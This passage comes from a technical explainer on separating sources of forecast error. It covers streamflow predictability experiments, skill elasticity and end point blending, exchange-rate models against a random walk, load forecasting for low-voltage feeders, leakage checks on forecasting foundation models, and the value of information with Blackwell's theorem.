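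Shukla and Lettenmaier (2011), in *Seasonal hydrologic prediction in the United States*, repeated the experiment for 48 regions covering the contiguous United States, with forecasts starting on the first day of every month. They divided the root-mean-square error of ESP by that of reverse-ESP, so a value below 1 means starting conditions matter more. Starting conditions generally influenced runoff more in the first month, and weather became more important after that. Better weather forecasts alone would help the Northeast and Southeast all year and the West mainly in autumn and winter. In spring and summer, the West would gain most from better estimates of snow and soil moisture.

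### Skill elasticity

ESP and reverse-ESP compare perfect knowledge with none, but no forecaster is at either extreme. Wood and Lettenmaier acknowledge that drawing the starting conditions from all past years almost certainly overstates how uncertain forecasters are about the snow.

Wood, Hopson and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying streamflow forecast skill elasticity to initial condition and climate prediction skill*, therefore tested intermediate levels. They mixed the actual values of each source with those of past years, giving the past years a weight w of 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9, 0.95 or 1. The mixture has w times the error of the past years' values and w² times their squared error, so it explains 100 × (1 − w²) percent of the variance. A weight of 0.5, for example, explains 75 percent.

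Wood and colleagues combined nine weights for the starting conditions with nine for the weather, making 81 combinations. They ran all of them for 424 US catchments, the areas that drain into a given point on a river, with a forecast from the start of every month for 30 years. This took more than 12 million ensemble forecasts.

The skill of the flow forecast can be plotted as a surface against the quality of the starting conditions and of the climate forecast. The slope of the surface in either direction is the skill elasticity. Suppose that improving the estimate of the starting conditions from 19 to 75 percent of the variance explained raises the skill of the flow forecast from 30 to 58 percent. The elasticity is then 28/56 = 0.5, so each extra percentage point of variance explained adds half a point of skill. Wood and colleagues found that improving the climate forecast can improve the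 flow forecast by a larger amount, which means an elasticity above 1, and that starting conditions are often the dominant influence.

The elasticity depends on where on the surface the analyst measures it. Wood and colleagues measured it around the ESP point, with perfect starting conditions and no knowledge of the weather. Arnal, Wood and colleagues (2017), in *An Efficient Approach for Estimating Streamflow Forecast Skill Elasticity*, measured it in the middle of the surface. For the starting conditions, their formula is

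E = average over c = 19, 44 and 75 of [S(75, c) − S(19, c)] / (75 − 19)

where S(a, c) is the skill of the flow forecast when the forecaster can explain a percent of the variance in the starting conditions and c percent in the weather. Averaging over three levels of weather knowledge has much the same purpose as averaging over orders in the Shapley value, because the result does not depend on a single assumption about the other input.

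### End point blending

Arnal and colleagues also looked for a way to avoid the 81 sets of runs. Their method, end point blending, uses only the four extreme ones: ESP, reverse-ESP, climatology and the perfect run, in which the model has both actual inputs. For any pair of weights, it draws 100 ensemble members from the four runs in set proportions. *Impact of Geology on Seasonal Hydrological Predictability in Alpine Regions* (2020) writes the proportion as

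(1 − |x − w₁|) × (1 − |y − w₂|)

where w₁ is the weight for the starting conditions, w₂ is the weight for the weather, and x and y are the weights of the extreme run itself, each 0 or 1. With w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 0.5, for example, the new ensemble has 45 members from the perfect run, 45 from ESP, 5 from reverse-ESP and 5 from climatology.

Arnal and colleagues tested the method on 18 of the 424 catchments, using forecasts of flow over the first three months. They measured skill by R², the squared correlation between the ensemble average and the model's simulated flow. The elasticities from end point blending were almost identical to those from the full set of runs. A simpler shortcut, interpolating skill linearly between the four corners of the surface, almost always gave the same dominant source but often underestimated the elasticities.

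The close match follows mathematically when a hydrological model simply adds the effects of snow and weather, because the average of the blended ensemble then equals the average flow from blended inputs, apart from chance in drawing the members. Arnal and colleagues expect larger differences for models that respond nonlinearly or have thresholds.

The elasticities varied by season and catchment. On the snowmelt-fed Crystal River in Colorado, forecasts made at the start of February, March and September would gain more from better climate forecasts, while forecasts made at the start of the other nine months would gain more from better starting conditions. For the Chattooga, Nantahala and New Rivers, summer forecasts would benefit from better climate forecasts. In three other catchments, better climate forecasts would help at almost any time of year.

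Some of these conclusions depended on the choice of score. Arnal and colleagues recalculated the elasticities with the mean absolute error, the CRPS, and the CRPS split into a reliability part and the remainder. The results were similar for all of these except the reliability part, although for the Crystal River the estimated benefit of improving the dominant source was larger in some months with R² than with the mean absolute error or the CRPS.

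The elasticities for reliability were sometimes negative, meaning that better inputs made the ensemble less reliable. According to Arnal and colleagues, this can happen when better information narrows the ensemble without reducing its bias enough, so the actual flow falls outside it more often. End point blending also gave different reliability results from the full set of runs. One likely reason is that a blended ensemble combines members that equal the simulated flow exactly with members from widely scattered years, while blending the inputs moves every member closer to the simulated flow.

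The rainfall input to *Hapi* (2026), a model that forecasts river flow across the United States, matters much more for warnings of extreme floods than for overall accuracy. The paper's main test uses reanalysis rainfall for the days ahead as if it were known. Adding strong noise to that rainfall lowered the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which measures how much a model reduces mean squared error compared with always forecasting the average flow, only from 0.990 to 0.987 at 48 hours. The F1 score for floods that occur once in 100 years on average fell from 0.269 to 0.039. F1 is 1 when a model forecasts every flood and raises no false alarms. The paper notes that the noise does not match the errors of any real weather service.

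The Alpine study applied end point blending to the Passirio and the Gadera, two catchments of similar size and climate in the Italian Alps. Hard rock beneath the Passirio stores little groundwater, so the river reacts quickly to rain, while the permeable rock beneath the Gadera stores much more. Starting conditions mattered for up to four months in the Gadera and two months in the Passirio. To calculate each input's contribution, the study divided its elasticity by the sum of both elasticities. For forecasts made in winter and spring, the contribution of the starting conditions was up to 44 percent higher in the Gadera than in the Passirio.

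Contributions of this kind always add up to 100 percent, even when the inputs interact, and they do not show how large the gains are. Elasticities of 0.6 and 0.2 give the same contributions, 75 and 25 percent, as elasticities of 0.06 and 0.02. If one elasticity is negative, the other input's contribution rises above 100 percent. The analyst should therefore report the elasticities too.

### Adding sources of error step by step

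Some inputs go through several processing stages before reaching the model, and each stage can add error. Climate models, for example, often predict monthly rainfall for grid cells hundreds of kilometres wide, but a hydrological model needs daily rainfall for much smaller areas. *Decomposition of Sources of Errors in Monthly to Seasonal Streamflow Forecasts* (Sinha, Sankarasubramanian and Mazrooei, 2014) separated the errors from these stages for the Apalachicola River in the southeastern United States, using data from 1981 to 2010.

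They ran the same hydrological model with a series of rainfall inputs, each containing one more source of error than the one before.

| Rainfall input | Source of error added |
|---|---|
| Observed daily rainfall on a fine grid | None |
| Observed monthly totals, spread over days by a statistical method | Disaggregation (from months to days) |
| Observed monthly totals on a coarse grid, converted to the fine grid and then to days | Downscaling (from coarse to fine grid) |
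| The climate model's monthly forecast, converted in the same way | The rainfall forecast itself |

The disaggregation error is the root-mean-square difference between the flow in the second row and a reference flow, either the model's flow with observed daily rainfall or the river's measured flow. The downscaling error is the root-mean-square difference between the flows in the second and third rows, and the forecast error is the difference between the third and fourth. Sinha and colleagues estimated the effects of unknown weather and unknown starting conditions separately with ESP and reverse-ESP, using the average of each ensemble as the forecast.

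Disaggregation caused more error than downscaling in every month. The statistical disaggregation method tended to spread heavy rain over too many days. For example, it completely missed the peak rainfall of 2 to 6 July 1994. More of the water then soaked into the simulated soil and evaporated, so too little reached the river. A better climate model would not correct this error, which arises even with perfect monthly rainfall.

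When Sinha and colleagues compared one-month-ahead forecasts with the measured flow, downscaling generally caused the smallest error, followed by the hydrological model and disaggregation. The starting conditions and the climate model's rainfall forecast caused larger errors, and using past years' weather caused the largest. In autumn the hydrological model's own error dominated, and all the forecasts performed about equally badly. When they compared three-month-ahead forecasts with the hydrological model's own flow, unknown starting conditions caused the smallest error and unknown weather still caused the largest.

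The step errors do not generally add up to the total. If disaggregation changes the flow by 4 units and downscaling by 3, in root-mean-square terms, the combined error is 5 units when the two changes are unrelated. It is 7 when the changes are always proportional and in the same direction, and 1 when they are proportional and in opposite directions. The result for each step also depends on the order of the steps. Sinha and colleagues measured downscaling only on rainfall they had already disaggregated.

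The order also matters in a recent flood study. *C-STRIDE* (2026) describes an AI model that predicts flooding across a whole river basin from the past readings of a few stream gauges, with or without terrain and rainfall data. The study compares an upper reference, which uses the rainfall observed during the forecast hours, with runs that use noisy rainfall or none. The table gives the one-step-ahead error over four flood events.

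| Information | Error |
|---|---|
| Gauges only | 18.14% |
| Gauges and terrain | 14.23% |
| Gauges, terrain and observed rainfall | 10.63% |

Adding terrain data gained 3.91 percentage points, and adding rainfall after it gained another 3.60. Rainfall added on its own gained less than terrain did, so terrain has the larger Shapley value. Over 24 hours, the versions without rainfall accumulated much larger errors, because gauge readings do not show rain that has not yet fallen. A company running such a model can get the full gain from terrain today, because terrain does not need forecasting, but it would need a perfect rain forecast to get the full gain from rainfall.

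*HydroDiffusion* (2025) first tests a river flow forecasting model on 531 catchments with observed weather, then reruns it with archived weather forecasts.

An analyst can divide a loss of accuracy by kind of error rather than by input. *AIFL* (2026), a global model of daily river flow, becomes less accurate as its weather forecasts extend from one day ahead to ten. Nearly all of the loss comes from a lower correlation with the measured flow, while the average flow and its variability stay about right. The paper attributes this to weather forecasts that mistime the rain, an error that correcting the rainfall totals would not fix. The paper treats the one-day-ahead result as the best the model can achieve, but that result already includes the errors of a one-day weather forecast.

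## What the remaining error means, and why perfect inputs sometimes do not help

The error that remains with perfect inputs combines irreducible uncertainty and model error, and the perfect-input run measures only their sum. An input gap that is close to zero or negative can have at least four causes, and the analyst needs another run to find out which one applies.

### Four readings of a small or negative gap

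Perfect inputs may help little because the inputs are already good. If the town whose demand is 100 + 2X + noise forecasts only an hour ahead, its weather forecast might explain 98 percent of the variance in temperature. Perfect temperatures would then lower the operational error only from 16.7 to 16 MW². The analyst can check this explanation by making the temperature inputs worse on purpose. If the error rises steeply, the forecast depends on temperature, and the company should keep paying for good weather data even though better data would barely improve the forecast.

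Perfect inputs may not help because the input barely affects the quantity being forecast. In a town where homes heat with gas and nobody has air conditioning, electricity demand might change by only 0.2 MW per degree of temperature. The no-input baseline, the operational run and the perfect-input run would then all have errors between 16.0 and 16.4.

The model may be unable to use the input. Suppose demand really rises by 2 MW per degree but the model, because of a poor design or a bad fit, adds only 0.1. Perfect temperatures lower its error from 49.2 to 48.5, a gap as small as the one for the hour-ahead forecast. Fitting a different kind of model to the actual temperatures distinguishes this case from the gas-heated town, because here the error drops to 16. A simpler check is to plot the errors of the perfect-input run against temperature. Here the forecast falls short by another 1.9 MW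 for every extra degree, while in the gas-heated town the errors show no pattern.

The model's errors may be compensating for errors in the input. In the example from the section on bounds, a weather service forecasts temperatures 2 °C too low and a demand model starts from 104 MW instead of 100. Perfect temperatures raise the error from 23.2 to 32, correcting only the model raises it to 39.2, and correcting both lowers it to 16. If separate teams look after the weather data and the model, each will find that its own improvement makes the forecast worse.

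| Reading | No-input baseline | Operational run | Perfect-input run | Further run | Error in the further run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs already good | 52 | 16.7 | 16 | Degrade the temperature until it explains 50% of the variance | 34 |
| Input barely matters | 16.4 | 16.1 | 16 | Fit a different kind of model to actual temperatures | 16 |
| Model cannot use the input | 52 | 49.2 | 48.5 | Fit a different kind of model to actual temperatures | 16 |
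| Errors compensate | 52 | 23.2 | 32 | Correct the temperatures and the model's constant together | 16 |

More than one of these interpretations can apply in a real case. They assume that the perfect values are accurate and that the test covers enough cases, since a badly placed thermometer or a short record can also shrink the gap.

### Exchange-rate models that lost to a random walk

In economics, the classic case of perfect inputs that did not help is a study of exchange rates in the 1970s. Theories of the time explained exchange rates by differences between two countries in money supply, income, interest rates and expected inflation, and sometimes by their trade balances. Models built on these theories fitted past data reasonably well. *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies* (Meese and Rogoff, 1983) tested whether they could forecast better than a random walk, which predicts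 that the exchange rate will stay where it is today.

Meese and Rogoff used monthly data from March 1973, when the major currencies began to float, to June 1981. They fitted each model on the data up to November 1976, forecast the exchange rate one, three, six and twelve months ahead, then added a month of data, refitted the model and forecast again. The economic models also needed future money supplies, incomes and interest rates. Meese and Rogoff supplied the actual values, to rule out the defence that the models were sound and only their inputs were hard to predict.

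The table shows the root-mean-square error in percent for a version of the test that used price levels instead of money supplies. The three models differ in whether prices adjust immediately or slowly and whether the trade balance matters.

| Exchange rate | Months ahead | Random walk | Flexible prices | Sticky prices | Sticky prices and trade balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar/mark | 1 | 3.17 | 3.31 | 3.78 | 3.68 |
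| | 12 | 12.98 | 15.25 | 16.89 | 17.52 |
| Dollar/yen | 1 | 3.70 | 3.70 | 4.42 | 4.18 |
| | 12 | 18.31 | 21.80 | 20.55 | 20.65 |
| Dollar/pound | 1 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 2.78 | 2.94 |
| | 12 | 9.96 | 12.51 | 12.28 | 14.77 |
| Dollar against ten currencies | 1 | 1.99 | 2.18 | 2.29 | 2.48 |
| | 12 | 8.65 | 10.48 | 9.52 | 9.45 |

At twelve months, every model was worse than the random walk, by 9 to 48 percent. The result was the same in the main version of the test and with other definitions of money, other ways of estimating the coefficients, and other start and end dates. There were scattered exceptions. For example, the sticky-price model forecast the yen/mark rate twelve months ahead with an error of 16.0 percent, against 19.4 percent for the random walk. But no model consistently beat the random walk.

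The models may even have had more help than a perfect forecaster of the economy could have given them. Central banks sometimes change interest rates in response to the exchange rate, so the actual later interest rates can contain information about the target, like the electricity price in the town's demand model. The same feedback distorts the estimated coefficients, so Meese and Rogoff also tried instrumental variables, a method that estimates a coefficient only from changes in the input that the target did not cause, but the models still forecast poorly.

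They listed several other possible causes. The coefficients might be imprecise, because each model had several to estimate from a few years of data, while the random walk has none. The true relationships might have shifted with the two oil shocks and changes in economic policy. Or the theories might be wrong about how people hold money, how prices in different countries move together or how investors form expectations of inflation.

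*The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models* (Meese and Rogoff, 1983), a companion study, tested whether imprecise coefficients explained the models' poor forecasts. It took the coefficients from theory and earlier research, tried a wide range of plausible values and estimated little more than a constant from the exchange-rate data. The models still lost to the random walk at horizons of up to twelve months, so imprecise coefficients were not the main cause, and no other single dominant cause emerged. Beyond a year, some of the models occasionally beat the random walk.

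The companion study also estimated how much of the uncertainty in each exchange rate came from unexpected movements in the rate itself and how much from the economic variables. For the dollar and the mark, movements in the rate itself accounted for 79 or 94 percent of the forecast variance one month ahead, depending on an assumption about which variables react first, and 48 or 60 percent three years ahead. The economic inputs therefore seem to matter more at longer horizons, which fits the occasional successes there.

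Later research gives another reason why actual values might not help. In *Exchange Rate Models Are Not as Bad as You Think*, Engel, Mark and West point out that the standard models themselves imply an exchange rate that behaves almost like a random walk. In these models, short-run movements come mainly from changes in what investors expect about the future. If that is right, the input that moves the exchange rate next month is the change in expectations, which the 1983 test never supplied. Next month's actual money supply is a poor substitute for it. They also found that out-of-sample forecasts improve at long horizons and when the analyst estimates one model on many countries together.

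The relationship may also have changed since the 1970s. Engel and Wu (2024), in *Exchange Rate Models are Better than You Think*, found that a model with real interest rates, expected inflation, the US trade balance and measures of global risk fits the dollar well in the 21st century. The fit was poor from the 1970s to the early 1990s and has improved almost steadily since. They attribute the improvement to central banks now aiming at stated inflation targets. But they mostly test how well the model explains past data, and the models of the 1970s also did reasonably well on that test.

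Exchange-rate forecasting results remain mixed. A survey of 8,413 published forecast errors found that some kinds of model beat the random walk, especially linear models based on differences in price levels. In another comparison, no model beat it consistently on mean squared error, although some did better at forecasting whether a currency would rise or fall. In *Machine Learning and the Random Walk Puzzle* (2026), four machine-learning methods failed to beat the random walk for the Canadian dollar, and their forecasts depended mostly on the latest exchange rate.

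Izadyar (2026), in *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability*, had ChatGPT and DeepSeek rate the economic strength of each major currency from published data. Buying the strong currencies and selling the weak ones earned an annual Sharpe ratio (return above that of a safe investment, divided by its standard deviation) of more than 0.7. This strategy needs only the ranking of currencies to be right on average, so it can succeed even if every forecast has a larger error than a random-walk forecast. Izadyar ran several checks that the models had not memorised what happened.

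### Temperature on a hundred streets

Perfect inputs also did not help in a study of electricity demand, which usually depends heavily on temperature. In *Short Term Load Forecasts of Low Voltage Demand*, Haben, Giasemidis and colleagues (2018) forecast the hourly load of 100 feeders in Bracknell, a town in the south of England. A low-voltage feeder is a cable that carries power from a local substation to the customers on a few streets. Most of these feeders supplied only homes, 45 on average. The researchers forecast up to four days ahead and tested the forecasts on 53 days in October and November 2015.

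Haben and colleagues ran five methods without temperature, with temperature forecasts, and with temperatures measured at a weather station 16 km away. The table gives the average MAPE over all feeders and horizons.

| Method | No temperature | Forecast temperature | Actual temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly pattern plus recent errors | 14.65% | 20.17% | 20.03% |
| The same with a yearly cycle | 14.64% | 15.36% | 15.16% |
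| Seasonal regression with a trend | 15.42% | 15.16% | 15.39% |
| Seasonal regression without a trend | 15.66% | 15.48% | 15.66% |
| Probability estimate from similar hours | 16.54% | 17.16% | 17.02% |

The best method was more accurate without any temperature data, and actual temperatures barely improved the two seasonal regressions. Both regressions did slightly better with forecast temperatures than with actual ones, by about 0.2 percentage points, but with only 53 test days this difference may be chance. For the method with a yearly cycle, actual temperatures improved the day-ahead forecast on only 10 of the 100 feeders, and never by more than 1.5 percent.

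Two further results suggest that temperature barely matters for these streets. The temperature forecasts were almost twice as inaccurate four days ahead as one day ahead, but the error of the seasonal regression with a trend rose only from 15.12 to 15.16 percent. Haben and colleagues compared the distribution of errors with and without forecast temperatures for each feeder and hour of the day, 2,400 comparisons in all. The distributions differed significantly in 40 of them, and temperature improved the forecast in only 16 of those.

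Demand follows the time of year more closely than it follows the temperature of a particular day. Taken hour by hour, load and temperature had an average correlation of −0.47, but both follow the seasons. This would also explain the worst result in the table, where the simplest method's error rose from 14.65 to about 20 percent when temperature was added, even though the model was given the actual temperatures. That method had no yearly cycle, so it probably used temperature as a substitute for the season. This is a fault in the model, and adding the yearly cycle removed most of it. An analyst who tried only this method would have seen that adding temperature increased the error, but not why.

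Ludwig and colleagues found that weather improves forecasts of total British demand, but on a single street the habits of a few dozen households create much more noise relative to the load. If the customers on a feeder behaved independently, the percentage error would shrink with the square root of the feeder's size, and the relationship fitted to 88 of the feeders was very close to that. A feeder with four times the demand had about half the percentage error. Much of the remaining error is therefore probably irreducible for any model that uses only the calendar, the weather and past load. The result may not apply to deep winter, which the test left out, or to places with electric heating or air conditioning.

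### Giving the model the answer

An analyst can test whether a model is able to use an input by copying the target, including its future values, into an input column. A model that can use inputs should then forecast almost perfectly. Because this is deliberate leakage, the accuracy doesn't measure forecasting skill. But if the model still forecasts badly, a small input gap from the same model is not evidence about the input.

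Dange and Sarawagi (2025), in *TFMAdapter*, ran this check on Moirai, a general-purpose forecasting model that accepts future inputs. They tested three sizes of the model, with 14 to 311 million parameters, on four standard datasets. The copied target reduced the error, especially for the larger versions, but all three stayed far from a perfect forecast. A small statistical adapter, which they fitted to the history of each series to combine the general-purpose model's forecast with the inputs, did reach a perfect forecast.

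The same weakness appeared with ordinary inputs. For German day-ahead electricity prices, Moirai had a mean absolute error of 5.65 without inputs and 5.72 with forecasts of quantities such as demand and wind power. With the adapter, the error was 4.38. On a set of daily temperature series, where the inputs were other closely related series, adding the inputs raised Moirai's error from 0.209 to 0.360, while the adapter reduced it to 0.084. Moirai's results without the adapter would have wrongly suggested that these inputs were useless.

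Chronos-2 passes the check. In *Foundations without Fundamentals*, Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave it random walks, which cannot be forecast from their own past, along with a copy of the target as an input. When the copy included the future values, Chronos-2 predicted the target nearly perfectly.

Chronos-2 failed when the same information was given in another form. In the main test, the input was a copy of the target shifted 48 steps ahead, so its past values already contained the entire 48-step forecast period. To use it, a model has to detect the delay. Without this input, Chronos-2's error on random walks was 1.02 times that of repeating the last value. With it, the error was 0.98 times that baseline, so the input barely helped.

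Real data showed the same pattern. Ghoroghchian and colleagues forecast the flow of the Delaware River with readings from a second gauge about 100 miles away. Water-level changes at the two gauges are roughly 14 hours apart. The extra gauge reduced Chronos-2's error by 5.9 percent and that of DLinear, a linear model with 840 parameters, by 24.2 percent. Further training on series with such leading inputs improved Chronos-2 by 17 to 24 percent on that kind of task, depending on the measure, so its design does not prevent it from learning to use them.

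The copied target should therefore have the same form, delay and missing values as the real input. Even then, the check only tests whether the model can copy an input. It may still miss a nonlinear relationship, such as demand that rises on both cold and hot days.

### Simulated data with a known best forecast

With real data, nobody knows the best possible forecast, so the analyst can't tell how much of the remaining error a better model would remove. With simulated data, the analyst chooses the process that generates the target and can calculate the best forecast from it. Suppose the town's model adds 3 MW per degree and has an expected squared error of 25 with perfect inputs. On real evenings, the analyst can estimate only that total. On simulated evenings, the analyst also knows that the best forecast is 100 + 2X, and can calculate that the model's average squared distance from it is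 9 and the other 16 is noise.

In *Beyond Average Error Through Oracle-Informed Stress Tests for Time-Series Forecasting*, Lin, Zuo and colleagues (2026) used this idea to find out why forecasts get worse when conditions change. They generated pairs of series with the same random seed and the same settings except for one feature, such as the size of the noise or how often the series jumped between two states. They then split any increase in expected squared error into added noise and added distance from the best forecast.

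They first tested the method on three cases with a known answer:

- When the two series were identical, the method reported no change in any of 400 comparisons.
- When they doubled the standard deviation of the noise and left the predictable part alone, it attributed all but 0.2 percent of the increase to noise.
- When they hid the latest value from a model whose next value depends on it, the noise stayed the same and the method attributed the whole increase to distance.

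In the hidden-value case, the distance grew because the model lacked information, not because its design was poor. The distance in this study combines two parts of the three-way split, missing information and model error, because the reference forecast sometimes uses facts about the simulated process that the models never receive. To isolate model error, an analyst should calculate the best forecast from exactly the inputs the model has.

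Lin and colleagues tested 24 forecasters: 15 trained on the simulated series, five pretrained general-purpose models and four statistical methods. When the series switched between states more often, 14 of the 24 had a larger actual error even though their forecasts moved closer to the best possible forecast. The series had become harder to predict, but someone who saw only the error would have blamed the models. The ranking of the forecasters by how well they coped with changes also depended on how far ahead they were forecasting, with a correlation of only 0.62 between the rankings for the next 24 steps and for steps 97 to 192.

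Their clearest result comes from a simulated system of four series that influence one another. They strengthened this influence to three levels and tested six of the models. Distance from the best forecast accounted for only 0.7 to 3.9 percent of the added error, and noise accounted for the rest. Better models could therefore have removed very little of the added error.

The share applies only to the increase in error, so a model could have been far from the best forecast both before and after the change. The share also depends on the kind of system. In a linear system, stronger influence between the series spreads each random shock further, so noise was bound to increase. The share was 0.8 to 3.0 percent in an eight-series system and reached 9 percent in a test of three different patterns of influence, but these systems were also linear.

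Simulated results can also be due to chance. Lin and colleagues chose five patterns from their first set of series, wrote down what they expected and tested them on three new sets. Only one pattern appeared as predicted in all three, and another was the opposite of what they predicted each time.

A company can apply the method by building a simulator that resembles its own data, but the result depends on the simulator. If the analyst generates demand from the forecasting model itself, the model will look perfect.

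### Scoring a model against its own output

Some studies, such as Wood and Lettenmaier's streamflow experiments, deliberately use the hydrological model's own simulation as the reference instead of measured river flow. This works in basins without a gauge and isolates the effect of the inputs. But the perfect-input run then has zero error by construction, so the results show none of the model's error.

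In the town, the analyst would score the operational run against the model's forecast from the measured temperature. The two forecasts differ by the model's slope times the unforeseen part of the temperature, which has a variance of 1.8. The table compares this with scoring against actual demand. Skill is measured relative to a forecast that assumes average temperature.

| MW added per degree | Input gap, own output (MW²) | Input gap, actual demand (MW²) | Skill, own output | Skill, actual demand |
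|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 7.2 | 7.2 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 16.2 | 5.4 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 28.8 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |

A model that adds 4 MW per degree is useless for forecasting demand, yet when scored against its own output it appears as skilful as the correct model. Scored this way, it also makes better weather forecasts look four times as valuable as they would be to a town with the correct model. In real use, better weather forecasts would not help until someone corrected the slope.

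Scores against a model's own output show how uncertainty in the inputs spreads through that model. To find out how better inputs would affect real forecasts, an analyst must also score the runs against measurements. If perfect inputs change the two scores by very different amounts, the model is probably responding too strongly or too weakly to its inputs. Measurements also have errors, so a small difference is weak evidence of either problem.

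### Starting conditions optimised with hindsight

A weather forecast starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. Small errors in that estimate grow as the forecast runs, and meteorologists have long put the limit for useful day-by-day forecasts at about two weeks. A perfect-input run would need the true state of the atmosphere, which nobody knows. The best available substitute is a reanalysis, which also contains errors.

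Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model*, looked for better starting conditions for GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. Because GraphCast is a neural network, a computer can calculate how a small change in each starting value would change the forecast's error. They used these calculations to adjust the reanalysis until the forecast matched the later weather more closely, and repeated this for two forecasts a day throughout 2020. On average, the adjusted starting conditions reduced the error ten days ahead by 86 percent, and the forecasts kept some skill for more than 30 days.

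The adjusted conditions could be closer to the true atmosphere, or they could be wrong in a way that cancels GraphCast's faults. The section on bounds showed how errors can cancel in this way. If high humidity adds 6 MW to the town's demand, a temperature 3 °C too high makes the demand forecast exactly right. A water company that used that temperature to forecast water demand would do worse than with the real one.

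Vonich and Hakim gave GraphCast's adjusted conditions to Pangu-Weather, a different AI weather model. Its error fell by up to 21 percent, with the greatest improvement four days ahead. Pangu-Weather should not have gained if the adjustments had only cancelled GraphCast's own faults, and its gain should have been much closer to GraphCast's if they had only corrected the reanalysis. Vonich and Hakim conclude that the adjustments do some of both. The average adjustment was a large, coherent pattern, mainly a stronger Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Such a pattern could come from a persistent error in either the reanalysis or GraphCast.

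The transfer to a second model is also weaker evidence than it looks, because both models learned from the same reanalysis and may share faults that the same adjustment cancels. Comparing the adjusted conditions with measurements that the reanalysis did not use would be a more convincing test. So would adjusting the starting conditions using only the first five days of weather and then scoring the forecast for the days after that, because adjustments that describe the real atmosphere should still help on days not used to choose them.

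The 30-day result shows that GraphCast can stay close to the real weather for a month from a suitable starting point. Vonich and Hakim needed the later weather to find that starting point, so the result does not show that a forecaster could find it in advance. The two-week limit is a claim about how fast small errors grow in the atmosphere, so a model can test it only if errors grow at the same speed in the model. If they grow too slowly in GraphCast, the limit will appear longer than it is.

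## From a gain in accuracy to a gain in decisions

With perfect temperatures, the expected squared error of the town's demand forecast falls from 23.2 to 16 MW². That gain is worth money only if it changes a decision. If the town has a contract for unlimited power at a fixed price, it buys the same power at the same cost however good its forecast is. If it has to decide every afternoon whether to start a backup generator, an error of a few megawatts can be expensive, but only on days when demand is close to the limit of its usual supply.

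### The value of information

A fruit grower decides each spring evening whether to protect the blossom from frost. Protection costs 20 a night and always works. Frost on unprotected blossom costs 100 in lost fruit, and the chance of frost each night is 0.3. Always protecting costs 20 a night, and never protecting costs an average of 0.3 × 100 = 30 a night, so without a forecast the grower should protect every night.

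A grower who knew in advance which nights would be frosty would protect only on those, at an average cost of 0.3 × 20 = 6. The saving of 14 a night is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). It is the most that any forecast can be worth to this grower. If C(a, Y) is the cost of taking action a when the outcome is Y, then

EVPI = min over a of E[C(a, Y)] − E[min over a of C(a, Y)]

In the first term the grower picks one action for every night, and in the second a separate action for each outcome.

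The expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) is the saving from knowing one input X exactly:

EVPPI = min over a of E[C(a, Y)] − E[min over a of E[C(a, Y) | X]]

If the action is the forecast itself and the cost is its squared error, the first-order Sobol index measures this gain. Suppose frost comes on every night that is both clear and still, and on no others. Half of all nights are clear, 60 percent are still, and the two are independent. A grower who knows only whether the sky will be clear protects on clear nights and pays 10 on average. A grower who knows only whether the air will be still protects on still nights and pays 12. The two inputs are worth 10 and 8 separately but 14 together, because knowing either one avoids some of the same unnecessary protection.

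The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the expected saving from imperfect evidence, such as a forecast or a measurement. Its formula is the same as the EVPPI's, with the evidence in place of X. Suppose a service sends a warning before 80 percent of frosty nights and 10 percent of frost-free nights. The grower gets a warning on 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 31 percent of nights, and protecting the crop on those nights costs 6.2 when averaged over all nights. The service misses frost on 6 percent of nights, which adds an average of 6. The total is 12.2, compared with 20 without the service, so the warnings are worth 7.8, or 56 percent of the EVPI.

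| What the grower knows | Average cost per night | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Only the overall chance of frost | 20 | 0 |
| The service's warnings | 12.2 | 7.8 |
| Whether the air will be still | 12 | 8 |
| Whether the sky will be clear | 10 | 10 |
| Whether there will be frost | 6 | 14 |

Accuracy is a poor guide to these values. Protection pays whenever the chance of frost exceeds the cost of protection divided by the loss, which is 5 percent for a neighbour whose protection costs only 5. The chance of frost on a night without a warning is still 0.06/0.69, or about 9 percent, so the neighbour protects every night. The warnings are worth nothing to the neighbour, although they cut the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.11.

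A tiny gain in accuracy can be worth more. Suppose protection costs a grower 30 a night, the same as the average loss from leaving the blossom unprotected. A new input then shows that the chance of frost is 25 percent on half the nights and 35 percent on the rest. The Brier score improves by about 1 percent, from 0.21 to 0.2075, but the grower can now skip protection on the safer nights and save an average of 2.5 a night.

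### Blackwell's theorem

In the 1950s the statistician David Blackwell proved that information source A is worth at least as much as source B to every decision-maker, whatever their options, possible losses and prior beliefs, if and only if someone could produce B from A by adding noise. The noise may depend on A's output but not on the outcome itself.

One direction is easy to see, because anyone who has A could add the noise and then act as if they had B. The theorem adds the converse, that if B can't be produced by adding noise to A, then B is worth more than A for some decision.

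Suppose a faulty phone app randomly drops a quarter of the frost warnings. Growers who rely on it receive warnings before 60 percent of frosty nights and 7.5 percent of frost-free nights. The grower whose protection costs 20 pays 16.65 a night on average instead of 12.2. No grower can do better with the app than with the full warnings, whatever their costs.

Suppose a more cautious rival service sends a warning before 95 percent of frosty nights but also before 40 percent of frost-free ones. Neither service's warnings are a noisy version of the other's, so which is better depends on the grower. The table gives the average cost per night when each grower makes the best use of the warnings.

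| Cost of protection | No warnings | Original service | Cautious service | Perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 7.2 | 3 |
| 20 | 20 | 12.2 | 12.8 | 6 |
| 50 | 30 | 21.5 | 29.8 | 15 |

The cautious service is better for growers whose protection costs less than about 17.6, and the original service is better for those whose protection costs more, so growers can't choose between them by a single accuracy score.

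The same applies to the inputs of a forecasting model. If the town's temperature forecast contains no information about demand beyond what the actual temperature provides, it is equivalent to the actual temperature with noise added, so perfect temperatures are at least as good for every user. The bulletin that also covers cloud does not meet this condition, so some users would do better with it than with the measured temperature alone. Two competing weather forecasts usually won't meet it either.

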